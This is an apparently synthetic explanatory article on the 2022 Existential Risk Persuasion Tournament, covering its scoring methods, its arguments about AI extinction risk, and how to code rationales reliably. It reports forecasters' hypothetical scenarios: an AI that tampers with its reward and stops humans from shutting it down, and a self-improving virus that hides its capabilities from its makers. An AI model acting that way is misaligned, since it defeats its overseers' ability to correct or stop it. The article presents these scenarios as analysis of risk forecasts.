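# Written forecaster rationales in tournaments on existential risk

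## What the 2022 tournament asked forecasters to write

A forecaster rationale is the text in which a person or team explains a probability forecast, such as a 0.38% chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction by 2100. One forecaster who doubted that states would use biological weapons on a mass scale wrote of "struggling to see the incentive", given that bullets, poisons and nuclear weapons are all easier to aim. Bridget Williams quotes this rationale in an account of biological risk forecasts that she wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods.

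The rationales come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022. Participants forecast the risk of catastrophes from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other sources, and wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts. The economist Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, gave that figure in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024).

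When a risk has a history, a rationale can start from the base rate, which is how often such events have happened in the past. For a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years, XPT teams most often put the historical rate at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, according to Williams. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the lower rate compounds to 1 − (1 − 0.003)^78, or about 21%, and the higher one to about 24%. Most forecasters then went lower, and the team texts cite reasons such as vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. A reader can check each of these steps, but extinction by AI has no past rate to start from, so rationales about it have to rely on argument instead.

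### Who took part

The XPT had 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts. Superforecasters have a record of very accurate forecasts on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions, such as who will win a foreign election. Those in the XPT had either earned the label in a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues or finished near the top of later tournaments at Good Judgment Inc. Most of the experts were chosen for their knowledge of a particular risk area.

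FRI's own write-ups give different sizes for each pool. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. Hadshar evidently swapped the two figures.

The tournament used the word "expert" broadly. About 500 people applied, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, and research assistants then judged which of them were experts and in which fields. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) took more AI experts than climate experts because the tournament had more questions about AI. Of the 14 biorisk experts, eight were graduate students. FRI recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk and through the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about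 human extinction. A reader who replied to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) quoted figures from the full report showing that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample. Their rationales probably rely more on arguments that circulate in that community than the rationales of randomly chosen AI researchers would.

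### The two AI questions

FRI spent about six months on definitions. Karger said that earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from public annoyance to human extinction, and that people who start from different definitions cannot usefully disagree. The definition of an AI-caused existential catastrophe was about three pages long.

The extinction question asked for the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. The catastrophe question asked for the probability, by the same dates, that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humans within a five-year period. Ten percent of the 2022 population was about 800 million people.

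Hadshar reports the median, or middle, answer in each group. The expert rows cover only the AI experts and show in brackets how many answered.

| Question | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
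| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030 and about eight times theirs by 2100. The gap in percentage points is larger for the later date, rising from almost nothing to 2.6 points.

In the 2100 column, the superforecasters' median for extinction is about 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' is 25% of theirs. These percentages are rough, since a ratio of two medians is not the same as the median of individual forecasters' ratios. Still, the two groups appear to disagree much more about whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people than about whether such a disaster would lead to extinction.

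The smallest forecasts deserve the least trust. Karger concedes that researchers do not know how to elicit probabilities as low as 0.0001%, or one in a million. FRI also asked the general public about extinction, and a reader commenting on FRI's announcement pointed out that people who answered in odds ("1 in x") gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than those who answered in percentages. An FRI employee replied that the format probably had a weaker effect on tournament participants, though nobody had tested that.

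The two groups hardly differed on the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroid impacts, which both put at about 0.004% by 2100. Karger notes that a base rate is easiest to estimate for this risk, and takes the agreement as a sign that the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. This is only one question, but it fits the idea that people disagree when they have to argue without data.

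### Four stages, three kinds of text

In the first stage, each participant gave initial forecasts and reasons for them before seeing anyone else's answers. Everyone had to forecast the main existential risks. Each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more.

In the second stage, FRI put superforecasters and experts into separate teams. The expert teams mixed fields, so an AI researcher might debate AI with a nuclear weapons specialist. Team members compared their forecasts and revised them. In the third stage, FRI merged superforecaster teams with expert teams and asked everyone to update again. In the fourth stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts, and members could change their own answers if they learned something new. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022.

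FRI asked for explanations at every stage, and Williams takes the published medians from the last one. A rationale from the first stage may therefore not explain the forecast used in the median, because its writer had several later chances to change that forecast.

The stages produced three kinds of writing. The first is the individual rationale, in which a forecaster explains their own forecast. Williams says that FRI "encouraged" forecasters to write these, and their length and care varied. One participant who replied to FRI's announcement recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and finding most other people's notes hasty and hard to read.

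Discussion comments are the messages that team members left for one another in threads, at different times. They reply to a particular person on a particular point, and often make little sense without the preceding message. The same participant remembered waiting more than a week for feedback, by which point the original reasoning had faded, and described the team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another would have preferred live calls for questions this complicated. These are the memories of a few people who chose to comment, so we can't infer from them what a typical team was like, but they help explain why a thread might contain little discussion.

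FRI asked each team to write a team rationale, a shared wiki page combining its members' reasons. The page was to give the strongest case for the team's median, the cases for lower and higher forecasts that the team found plausible, and the main points of disagreement and uncertainty. No single member necessarily held all the views on a page. Williams warns that members took part to varying degrees and that the pages don't cover all the forecasters' opinions or represent a consensus. Team membership had also changed by the end. A commenter on FRI's announcement put dropout at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so fewer experts were available to write the later pages.

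Hadshar's summary of the AI arguments, including its quotations, draws on the team rationales. The teams condensed their members' reasons, and FRI's staff then condensed the teams' pages, so the summary is two steps removed from any individual forecaster. Karger also warned that the whole report's account of the arguments had passed through the researchers' own understanding.

FRI did not want written rationales about extinction from natural or engineered pathogens, because written discussion of these risks might produce dangerous information. It kept these questions out of the main tournament and asked them in separate surveys, which participants answered without giving reasons. The XPT therefore has no rationales for the superforecasters' forecast of a 0.012% chance of extinction from pathogens by 2100.

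### Reciprocal scoring

Paying forecasters for accuracy is straightforward when a question resolves soon. For the short-run questions, FRI set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. Bonuses don't work for questions about 2100, because few people will work harder today for a small bonus at the end of the century, and nobody could collect one for correctly forecasting extinction.

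FRI instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. For each long-run question, participants gave their own probability, then predicted both the superforecasters' answer and the field experts' answer.

Suppose Ana thinks AI extinction by 2100 has a 5% chance. She predicts a median of 1% for the superforecasters and 4% for the experts. Ben thinks the chance is 0.1% and predicts medians of 0.5% and 3.5%. The real medians were 0.38% and 3%. If we score them by simple error in percentage points, Ana is off by 0.62 and 1, and Ben by 0.12 and 0.5, so Ben gets the better score. Their own estimates of 5% and 0.1% don't affect the result.

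Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that payment for long-run questions depended on participants' predictions about other people, and that the report mostly presents participants' own beliefs, which were not incentivised. The medians in the table above are these unincentivised beliefs. Hadshar, however, presents the XPT forecasts as incentivised, in contrast to ordinary expert surveys.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a design paper that appeared in March 2022, before the tournament began, argued that asking forecasters to predict other people's answers can encourage honest forecasts. It proposed splitting highly accurate forecasters into separate teams, each of which predicts the other's median. If a team expects the other to study the question and answer honestly, it does best by doing the same. The teams need to be predicting skilled forecasters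 because, as Karger later put it, someone who has to predict a random passer-by's answer on a difficult subject may just say 50%.

Karger described a study that gives this method some support. It involved 1,500 members of the public in three groups of 500. One group made forecasts for no reward, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. But all the questions resolved quickly, so the study cannot show that the method works over eighty years.

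In the XPT, people with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower risks. Hadshar compares each group with its own top fifth on these scores. The median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among all superforecasters and 0.088% among their top fifth. Among AI experts it was 3% and 0.24%, though the 0.24% comes from only five people. Hadshar gives a good reason to be cautious about concluding that better judges are less worried. Superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts together. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. The superforecasters' high scores may therefore partly reflect how well they know each other. The design paper treats it as critical that forecasters do not know one another's starting views, and this familiarity comes close to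 breaking that condition.

### Prizes for persuasion

Scoring of this kind rewards numerical forecasts, but the XPT's organisers also wanted to reward the reasons behind them. They told applicants in a sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that participants would compete on accuracy and on the persuasiveness of their rationales. FRI's later announcement describes bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive rationales and also predicted other participants' forecasts well.

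The design paper gives two arguments for rewarding explanations. Policymakers will not act on a bare number, however sound the method behind it. And accuracy is a poor guide to understanding, because a forecaster can be right for bad reasons, or wrong while having a good grasp of what drives events. Karger and colleagues therefore proposed to judge an explanation by what it does for its readers. Let p be a reader's forecast before reading the rationale and p′ the forecast afterwards, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The rationale earns

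(p − y)² − (p′ − y)²

averaged over everyone who reads it. If a rationale moves a reader from 20% to 10% and the event never happens, it earns 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. If the event does happen, the result is 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17, and the writer pays for having misled someone. "Rewards go to educators, not demagogues," in the paper's phrase.

The trouble is that the formula needs y. On a question about extinction by 2100 there is no y to put in, and a prize that anyone can award in the meantime has to go by whether readers changed their minds or admired the text, which a demagogue can manage too. Even with an outcome in hand, squared errors barely register at this end of the scale. A rationale that moved a reader from the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38% would earn less than 0.001 if humanity survived. (The paper also allows logarithmic scores, which punish a confident mistake far more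 heavily.)

A prize for persuading encourages people to write more clearly and to spell out steps that they would otherwise keep in their heads. It also encourages them to choose arguments for their appeal to the reader. An expert who hopes to move superforecasters might lead with a base rate because superforecasters like base rates, even if the expert's own worry began elsewhere. People may also leave out doubts that weaken their case. Karger and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem, in which a team exaggerates a danger to win support for a policy it favours, and they hoped that fear of a bad reputation would prevent it. That safeguard depends on readers finding out later that the explanation made them less accurate, which they will not do for the 2050 and 2100 questions within any useful time.

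It is hard to judge how much the prize affected the writing. The hasty notes that one participant complained about were not polished advocacy. If people did tailor their arguments to the other side, it had little effect, since *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views.

### A theory of paying for reasons

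In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) ask what a rationale adds if a forecaster's number already sums up everything the forecaster knows. They answer that a rationale shows where people's information overlaps.

Suppose everyone starts at 1% for some event, and two forecasters then each move to 10%. In odds, each has gone from 1:99 to 1:9, an elevenfold increase. If they relied on independent evidence, a third person should multiply the two increases, which gives odds of 121:99, or 55%. If both read the same report, the third person should stop at 10%. The third person can't tell which case holds from the two numbers alone, but could if each forecaster wrote a sentence about where the 10% came from.

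In the model, each expert's information is a sum of small independent pieces, some of which other experts also hold. Experts report one after another, and each sees all the earlier reports. A rationale shows later experts the separate pieces instead of only their total, so they can count just the ones that are new to them. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a group whose members give rationales learns faster and ends up knowing more than one whose members exchange only probabilities.

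Srinivasan and colleagues then consider a payment scheme in which a supervisor reads the reports and keeps a running forecast. Each expert earns money according to how much their report improves that forecast, measured by a logarithmic score. This is similar to the 2022 formula. They point out that under any such scheme, experts will send only a number, because writing a rationale takes effort and doesn't change the supervisor's forecast any further. They suggest that the supervisor promise in advance to ignore any report without a rationale. Giving honest numbers with honest reasons is then an equilibrium, meaning that no expert can expect to gain by doing something else.

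FRI could not have used this scheme in 2022, and it would not transfer easily to extinction questions, because the supervisor's score also depends on the outcome. The paper does discuss an extension for cases where no outcome is available. Rationales in the model are also much tidier than those in the XPT. A rationale in the model shows exactly which pieces of information the expert holds, while a team wiki page combines the reasons of a dozen people who may have read the same few blog posts. This overlap matters when counting arguments, because five teams that cite the same worry may all have taken it from one source.

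## Sorting the tournament's AI arguments into categories

Hadshar sorted the arguments in the XPT's team rationales on AI under six questions. Will sufficiently advanced AI exist in time? Would it have the means to cause a catastrophe? Would it have an incentive to cause one? Would it emerge suddenly? Would it be misaligned, with goals that differ from those its developers intended? Would humans give it power? Hadshar treats the first two questions, about timing and means, as the core of the debate. For every question except the one about suddenness, Hadshar separately lists arguments for higher and lower forecasts, with quotations from nine teams, numbered 336 to 344.

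A few of the arguments are factual claims that a reader could look up, such as how quickly language models had improved by 2022, and a few others are base rates. Most are chains of reasoning about machines that nobody had built, where one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. Hadshar doesn't label the arguments by type, though the type greatly affects how far anyone can check them.

### Whether advanced AI arrives in time

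Team 341 thought a disaster of this size would probably require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, rather than just "today's level AI". On this view, anyone who doubts that AGI will arrive by 2100 has a reason to give a low forecast. Team 340 was less sure that AGI was necessary, and pointed out that narrower systems could do great damage if people built them into armies, energy supplies or finance.

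Much of the disagreement about timing was about scaling. Language models improve fairly regularly as developers add computing power and training data, in patterns researchers call scaling laws. If these laws continue to hold, developers might reach AGI by building much larger versions of current models. Team 337 recorded the opposite opinion, that current research "is a dead end for AGI", and team 340 expected AGI to need "at least one and probably a few paradigm-shifts". Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* quotes team 343's warning that earlier machine learning methods also improved quickly until they reached their limits. Such progress follows an S-shaped curve, and on the steep part "it's impossible to determine where the inflection point will be".

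Forecasters disagreed less about the facts than about what to infer from them. Team 344 called the newest models "extremely impressive", and few people in 2022 would have denied it. Team 341 noted that most human behaviour isn't digitised, so models can't learn from it. Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether scaling leads to AGI.

Both sides also used base rates, though these were rates at which past predictions had come true, not rates of disaster. Team 336 mentioned "previous bold claims on impending AGI (Kurzweil for example) that didn't pan out", referring to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Team 343 replied, in effect, that AI had recently been reaching milestones sooner than experts predicted. The sceptics were counting over about 75 years and their opponents over the last few. Team 341 saw this clearly, and put the main difference down to "projecting from very recent trends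 compared to taking the long view". There is no neutral way to choose the period. And a poor record of prediction is a reason to be uncertain about dates in both directions, which supports a very low forecast less well than the sceptics seem to have thought. (Events since 2022 have tested some of these timing arguments, which is more than we can say for most of the others.)

Some of the remaining arguments are hard to use. Team 339 said that a war might halt AI research, but also that it might start an arms race and speed the research up. Team 341 expected AGI projects to be attacked by hostile states, protesters and "crypto miners hungry for FLOPS" (computing power). Team 336 relayed a suggestion, which is hard to quantify, that we may be living in a simulation whose controllers would block "full" AI.

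### Whether it would have the means

Some arguments concern how an AGI in conflict with humanity could kill people. Forecasters with higher estimates listed methods including engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, self-replicating nanobots and control of supply chains. Team 341 wrote a story in which a military computer virus learns to improve itself, hides this from its makers and attacks on 1 May, using the International Workers' Day parades as cover. Such a story is good evidence that a route is conceivable, but it is poor evidence that the route is probable, because each detail that makes the events easier to picture also makes them less likely to happen as told.

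Team 343 listed two of the same mechanisms, new pathogens and purpose-built proteins, and put objections to each in brackets. The team argued that designing a pathogen that could kill 10% of humanity would take "a lot of laboratory experiments", and that producing new knowledge "is separate from intelligence". How much biology a very intelligent system could work out from existing data is one of the cruxes in the texts. If it could work out most of it, needing a laboratory would be a minor obstacle. Otherwise it would have to run thousands of slow experiments, which require buildings, supplies and probably people, any of which might lead to its detection.

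Forecasters who gave higher estimates had a general answer to such obstacles. An AI that could do AI research might keep improving itself, with each improvement helping it make the next, and end up with abilities that no list written in 2022 would include. Team 338 wrote that it could develop "technologies not currently contemplated". Nobody can refute this argument. Readers who already expect superhuman AI will think it the most important point in the debate, but sceptics can fairly complain that it would answer any objection.

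Team 341 also argued that "all it takes is one careless actor". For example, if each of 1,000 projects has a 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 1%. But this calculation only works if the projects' risks are independent. A near miss in the tenth project might frighten the people running the remaining 990 into taking more care, or lead governments to stop those projects.

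Several teams that argued for lower forecasts stressed that people would fight back. Team 336 pointed out that an AI trying to get control of mines, chip supplies and robot factories would face the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and others. Team 337 trusted people to "find ingenious ways to stay alive". Team 342 argued that AI helps defenders too. It might make a nuclear first strike easier or harder, and a system that can design a bioweapon may also be able to design the vaccine. The team conceded that making vaccines at scale takes time. This delay matters because a pathogen can spread before the factories are running.

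### Whether it would have an incentive

"What incentives would an AI have in taking action against human beings?" team 337 asked. It thought that AIs would not all have ill intent, and that one which did involve itself in human affairs would more likely control people than destroy them, since people are useful. It also wondered why an AI would fight over the Earth when there are far more resources in space. (An obvious reply is that it would have to start from here.)

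The fullest answer came from the AI expert on team 341. Developers often train an AI to maximise a reward, which is a number that goes up when the system does what they want. The expert's argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. For a capable enough AI, tampering with the reward is easier than earning it.
2. If humans noticed the tampering, they would try to reprogram the AI or shut it down.
3. The AI would foresee this.
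4. Its only protection would be to stop humans from interfering.
5. Stopping them would probably be catastrophic for humanity.

This reasoning is entirely theoretical, and mild disagreements about each step can change the result greatly. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at 33%, while someone who gives each step 50% ends up at 3%, a tenfold difference. The fourth step looks the weakest, because an AI might also hide the tampering or bargain.

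Team 337's point about ill intent doesn't really answer this argument, which requires no malice. In other scenarios, the harm to people is only a side effect. Team 338 suggested an AI that reduces the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from rusting, "without concern for the effects on organisms". Team 343 described one that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold. Team 342 worried about rival AGIs fighting over the future and "wiping out humans as a byproduct". These scenarios illustrate the general claim that a powerful system with almost any goal might destroy things people need. They are not predictions, and a forecaster could find the oxygen story silly and still accept the claim.

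### Whether it would emerge suddenly

Hadshar lists only arguments for higher forecasts here. The main one is again self-improvement. Team 336 argued that once an AI is about as good at AI research as its makers, it could redesign itself repeatedly and become superintelligent very quickly. Team 338 guessed that "5-15 additional orders of magnitude of computing power", or equally large gains in algorithms, would be enough to start such a feedback loop. That range, from a factor of 100,000 to a quadrillion, is consistent with the loop starting fairly soon or not for a very long time.

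Team 343 noted that the language model GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic although nobody had programmed it to, and that its predecessor, GPT-2, lacked some of GPT-3's abilities. These are factual claims, and they support the idea that new abilities can appear without warning, but they are far from showing that an AI could become superhuman within weeks.

Some forecasters surely expected slow progress, and their reasons probably ended up under timing. Much of the risk from sudden progress also comes through the other categories. If AI improves gradually, people have time to notice a misaligned system, regulate it and keep it away from weapons.

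### Whether it would be misaligned

The optimists here argued that efforts to make AI safe might succeed. Team 339 pointed out that AI safety had become a popular field, which might produce breakthroughs, and added that forecasters tend to "under-forecast 'defense'" when they have no base rate. Team 337 described a hope that developers would build in fail-safes, or that AGIs might be "controlled by other AGIs as checks on its actions". Using AGIs as checks helps only if those AGIs are trustworthy.

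Team 344 cited one of the few pieces of hard data in this category. In a forecasting tournament on the website Hypermind, participants underestimated AI progress in 2022 on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the single benchmark related to safety. The team called this "isolated, but illustrative". It is only one benchmark, so it can't show that safety research in general is falling behind.

Other arguments for higher forecasts concerned the people building AI. Teams 337 and 341 both noted that corporations may risk everyone else's lives to make money. Team 337 added that people may discount the danger because it sounds strange, and that someone worried about cancer or car accidents has little attention left for a collective risk. These claims about human behaviour could be compared with plenty of history, but the quoted passages don't do this. Team 336 linked misalignment to suddenness,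 arguing that engineers normally learn from failures but that with a sufficiently powerful system "we may not get many chances".

### Whether humans would give it power

Someone on team 344 wrote, "I just don't see AI being given enough control over anything dangerous enough". Team 338 recorded the view that a human would always stay in the loop. Team 339, by contrast, expected people to hand over important systems one step at a time for the sake of "efficiency and convenience".

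Teams 344 and 338 had an unusually direct disagreement about AI in nuclear warfare. Team 344 argued that nuclear warfare has built-in delays, so an AI's speed would add considerable risk and no benefit. Team 338 said that armed forces were already looking for ways to respond faster to a suspected attack, which would lead them to involve AI more. Unlike most of the disagreements, this one is partly factual. An expert on nuclear command systems could judge whether faster decisions would be useful and check what armed forces are buying. Both teams might be right, since armed forces sometimes buy things that make them less safe.

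The teams disagreed about regulation in a similar way but with less evidence. Team 341 quoted a hope for a law that says "don't train AIs to optimize humans". Team 337 reported that its optimists expected regulation to develop if AI became dangerous and that its pessimists "did not seem to think that regulation was possible". A base rate would have been useful here. Governments have regulated many dangerous technologies, usually after an accident, and forecasters could have asked how often governments acted in time, but Hadshar quotes nobody who did.

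### The 5,000-person threshold

The most common reason for thinking extinction unlikely was that it is hard to kill everyone. Hadshar quotes seven of the nine teams on this point, more than on any other. Team 339 wrote, "Killing all but 5,000 humans is incredibly difficult", using the number from the tournament's extinction question.

An AI that killed 99.9999% of eight billion people would leave about 8,000 alive, enough for the question to resolve as "no". Team 344 noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, who don't need the rest of civilisation. Team 343 compared such people to raccoons, which an AGI would have no reason to exterminate because they are no threat to it. Team 339 thought that even a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, would be unlikely to "search every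 small island population and jungle village" for raw materials.

The argument that remote communities would survive is strong if an AI kills people to protect itself, but much weaker if it kills them as a side effect. If an AI removes the oxygen or freezes the planet, a village in Papua New Guinea is no safer than Paris. The argument about means therefore depends on an assumption about incentives, which makes it hard to treat means and incentives as separate categories.

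Team 342 took the argument too far when it wrote that a single isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the worst possible bioweapon. That may be true, but the question counts fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. If all the uncontacted peoples together number ten thousand, one tribe would almost certainly have fewer than 5,000 members.

All of Hadshar's quotations about remote populations come from answers to the extinction question. Remote populations hardly matter to the catastrophe question, because an AI could kill 10% of humanity in big cities alone. A general argument about logistics applies to both questions, and team 341 used almost the same sentence for each, changing "nearly all of the population" to "10% of the population". This is odd, because killing a tenth of humanity is a very different task from killing nearly everyone.

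The median forecasts put a rough limit on how much arguments about survivors in deserts and on islands can explain. These arguments can explain the drop from each group's catastrophe forecast to its extinction forecast, but not the superforecasters' much lower catastrophe forecast, which accounts for most of their disagreement with the experts.

Forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, allow a crude comparison. Hadshar lists a Metaculus estimate of 3.99% for an AI failure that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and 1.9% for one that kills more than 95%. The second question allows 400 million survivors, so remote tribes are irrelevant, and its estimate is only about half the first. This would fit the idea that the 5,000 threshold pulls forecasts down. But *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, a question by the Metaculus user lbiii (2024),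 used the XPT's threshold, and the 76 people who answered gave 2%, which is no lower. The questions ran at different times with different forecasters, so the comparison is weak evidence, though it suggests that not everyone pays close attention to the threshold.

Both XPT questions also count only deaths. A reader of Hadshar's post asked what participants would have said about a future where people survive but permanently lose control to AI. The person who replied guessed that FRI had chosen extinction and catastrophe because they are easier to define. That is a reasonable motive, but the choice means that someone who expected this future could honestly write a reassuring rationale.

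A later FRI project shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it involved 22 people, half of them worried about AI risk and half sceptical. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. When they were asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population together with a large fall in wellbeing, the groups gave 40% and 30%. Since the time span and the outcomes changed together, we can't tell how much each affected the forecasts.

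### Missing counts and weights

Hadshar's summary lists arguments without showing how many forecasters held each one or how much it affected their forecasts. An argument that convinced eighty people gets one line, the same as an argument that one person mentioned and everyone else ignored. Hadshar also doesn't say whether superforecasters or experts made each argument, and the team numbers don't show this because the final teams contained both. A phrase such as "the team's AI expert" occasionally gives a clue, but the teams more often wrote about "optimists", "pessimists" or "some team members".

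A count of the quotations is hard to interpret. Hadshar supports the arguments with 37 notes, 17 of which quote only one team. Team 337 appears in 15 of the 37, while teams 340 and 344 appear in four each. Team 337 might have had more arguments, or it might just have written longer pages with more quotable sentences. One passage from team 341, about an AI doing its own research, appears under means, incentives and suddenness, so a simple count would include it three times. Hadshar gives no measure of whether a second reader would have sorted the passages the same way.

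Even the direction of an argument can be uncertain. Team 343 filed its planet-cooling scenario as a reason for a lower forecast, which Hadshar notes was a mistake. In the post on timelines, Hadshar marks two more mistakes, both by team 341 on a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. In one of them, the team listed impressive new models as a reason for a lower probability. The likely cause is a neighbouring question that asked for the date of advanced AI. Impressive models are a reason for an earlier date, and so a lower answer, on that question but a higher probability on the Bostrom question, so a team could easily copy the argument into the wrong box.

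The teams sometimes gave forecasts alongside their arguments. On the Bostrom question, an argument from team 344 goes with forecasts of 55% for 2030 and 100% for 2050. Team 337's remark that predictions tend to be "wildly optimistic" goes with forecasts near zero for 2030 and around 70% for 2100. These pairings don't show how much an argument changed anyone's forecast.

### How much could timing explain?

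FRI surveyed participants again after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023. It asked them to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and then to forecast human extinction. If superforecasters gave low numbers mainly because they thought AGI was far away, this assumption should have raised them a great deal. Hadshar reports these medians, with unconditional forecasts from the same people for comparison:

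| Forecast | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The superforecasters' median rose substantially, by a factor of about 4.4, but only to 1%. Even with AGI already in the world for thirty years, the typical superforecaster gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving to 2100. The reasons for this must come mostly from the other five categories.

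Timing also explains little of the disagreement between the groups. The experts' median forecast was about nine times the superforecasters' before assuming AGI by 2070, and six times after. In the same survey, Hadshar reports, superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance and AI experts gave it 20%. For the superforecasters, a 13% chance of AGI multiplied by a 1% risk given AGI accounts for 0.13 percentage points of their 0.225% forecast, and futures without AGI by 2070 account for the other 0.095. If they had accepted only the experts' 20% chance of AGI, their forecast would have risen to about 0.29%. If they had instead accepted only the experts' 6% risk given AGI, it would have risen to about 0.88%. Multiplying medians is rough, but accepting the experts' risk estimate clearly changes the forecast more than accepting their chance of AGI.

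This agrees with a passage from FRI's full report, which Scott Alexander quotes in his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament*. According to the report, the superforecasters' doubts were not mainly about another "AI winter", a period in which progress stalls. The two groups also gave similar forecasts for three AI benchmarks in 2030. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament whom Alexander also quotes, guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century was over how powerful AI would become. That is compatible with the survey, because two people can both expect something called AGI by 2070 while one imagines the equivalent of a competent office worker and the other imagines a system that can outthink every government. Alexander points out that the tournament had no question about superintelligence, so nobody can check which the forecasters had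 in mind.

The survey has its own problems. Participants received no reward for accuracy and did not discuss their answers, and OpenAI released ChatGPT while the survey was running. The forecasts are also hard to reconcile. In the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of Bostrom affirming AGI at 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, which suggests roughly 42% by 2070, far above the survey's 13%. The survey's stricter definition of AGI, as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative, may explain part of this gap. But it can't explain why superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 and only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. A single coherent forecaster could not give both answers, because the second period includes the first.

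The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, but the survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about "the probability of human extinction" and didn't mention a cause. In the tournament, the median forecast for extinction from all causes by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among all the experts, the same figures that the two groups gave in the survey after assuming AGI. The match may be a coincidence, since the groups were not identical and people like round numbers. But if some participants included nuclear war and pandemics in their survey answers, assuming AGI raised their estimate of AI risk by less than it appears from the table, and doubts about timing explain even less of the superforecasters' low forecasts.

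## Checking that a coding can be trusted

Another reader of the XPT's team rationales might not have sorted the arguments under the same six questions as Hadshar. Researchers can test this by having at least two people separately code the texts, that is, assign passages to categories by a written rule. If they mostly choose the same categories, other people can probably use the rule too. If they don't, any count of the arguments depends on who coded the texts.

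### From texts to counts

Researchers first choose the unit of text that a coder labels, which can be a sentence, an argument or a whole rationale. Sentences are easy to identify, but they don't match arguments well. Team 344 took three sentences to make one point about the Sahara and uncontacted tribes, while team 338 put two arguments in one sentence, saying that an AI might kill everyone either to remove a threat or as a side effect. A coder who labels whole rationales can record only whether an argument appears in the text. Arguments are probably the best unit for the XPT, but people can disagree about where one ends and the next begins. It helps if one person divides the texts first, so that both coders label the same passages.

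Then someone has to define the categories. For "killing everyone is physically hard", the rule might include any practical obstacle to reaching or killing nearly all humans, and exclude claims that an AI would have no reason to try. Team 343's comparison of remote tribes to raccoons is hard to label under this rule, because the team argued both that an AI would have to hunt these people down and that it would gain nothing by doing so. The rule must also say whether such a passage gets one label or two.

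Clearer definitions can greatly improve agreement between coders. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. On one task, about an adversary's domestic politics, their agreement was about 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They rewrote the definitions with explicit rules for mixed cases, coded the same texts again and reached 0.64. Practice may explain some of the gain, but several language models also improved with the new wording.

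The coders should work separately and without seeing the forecasts. A coder who knows that the writer gave a probability of 0.0001% may read an ambiguous sentence as sceptical, and a later finding that sceptics use sceptical arguments would then be partly circular. Deleting probabilities from the text and hiding whether the writer was a superforecaster or an expert would also help.

Coders often practise together before they start. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, used three rounds of practice before their coders labelled messages that teachers had sent to an AI service. Nakamura and colleagues allowed none, because people who discuss hard cases can develop shared habits that aren't in the written rule. Practice is fine if the coders add their decisions to the rule and leave the practice texts out when they calculate agreement.

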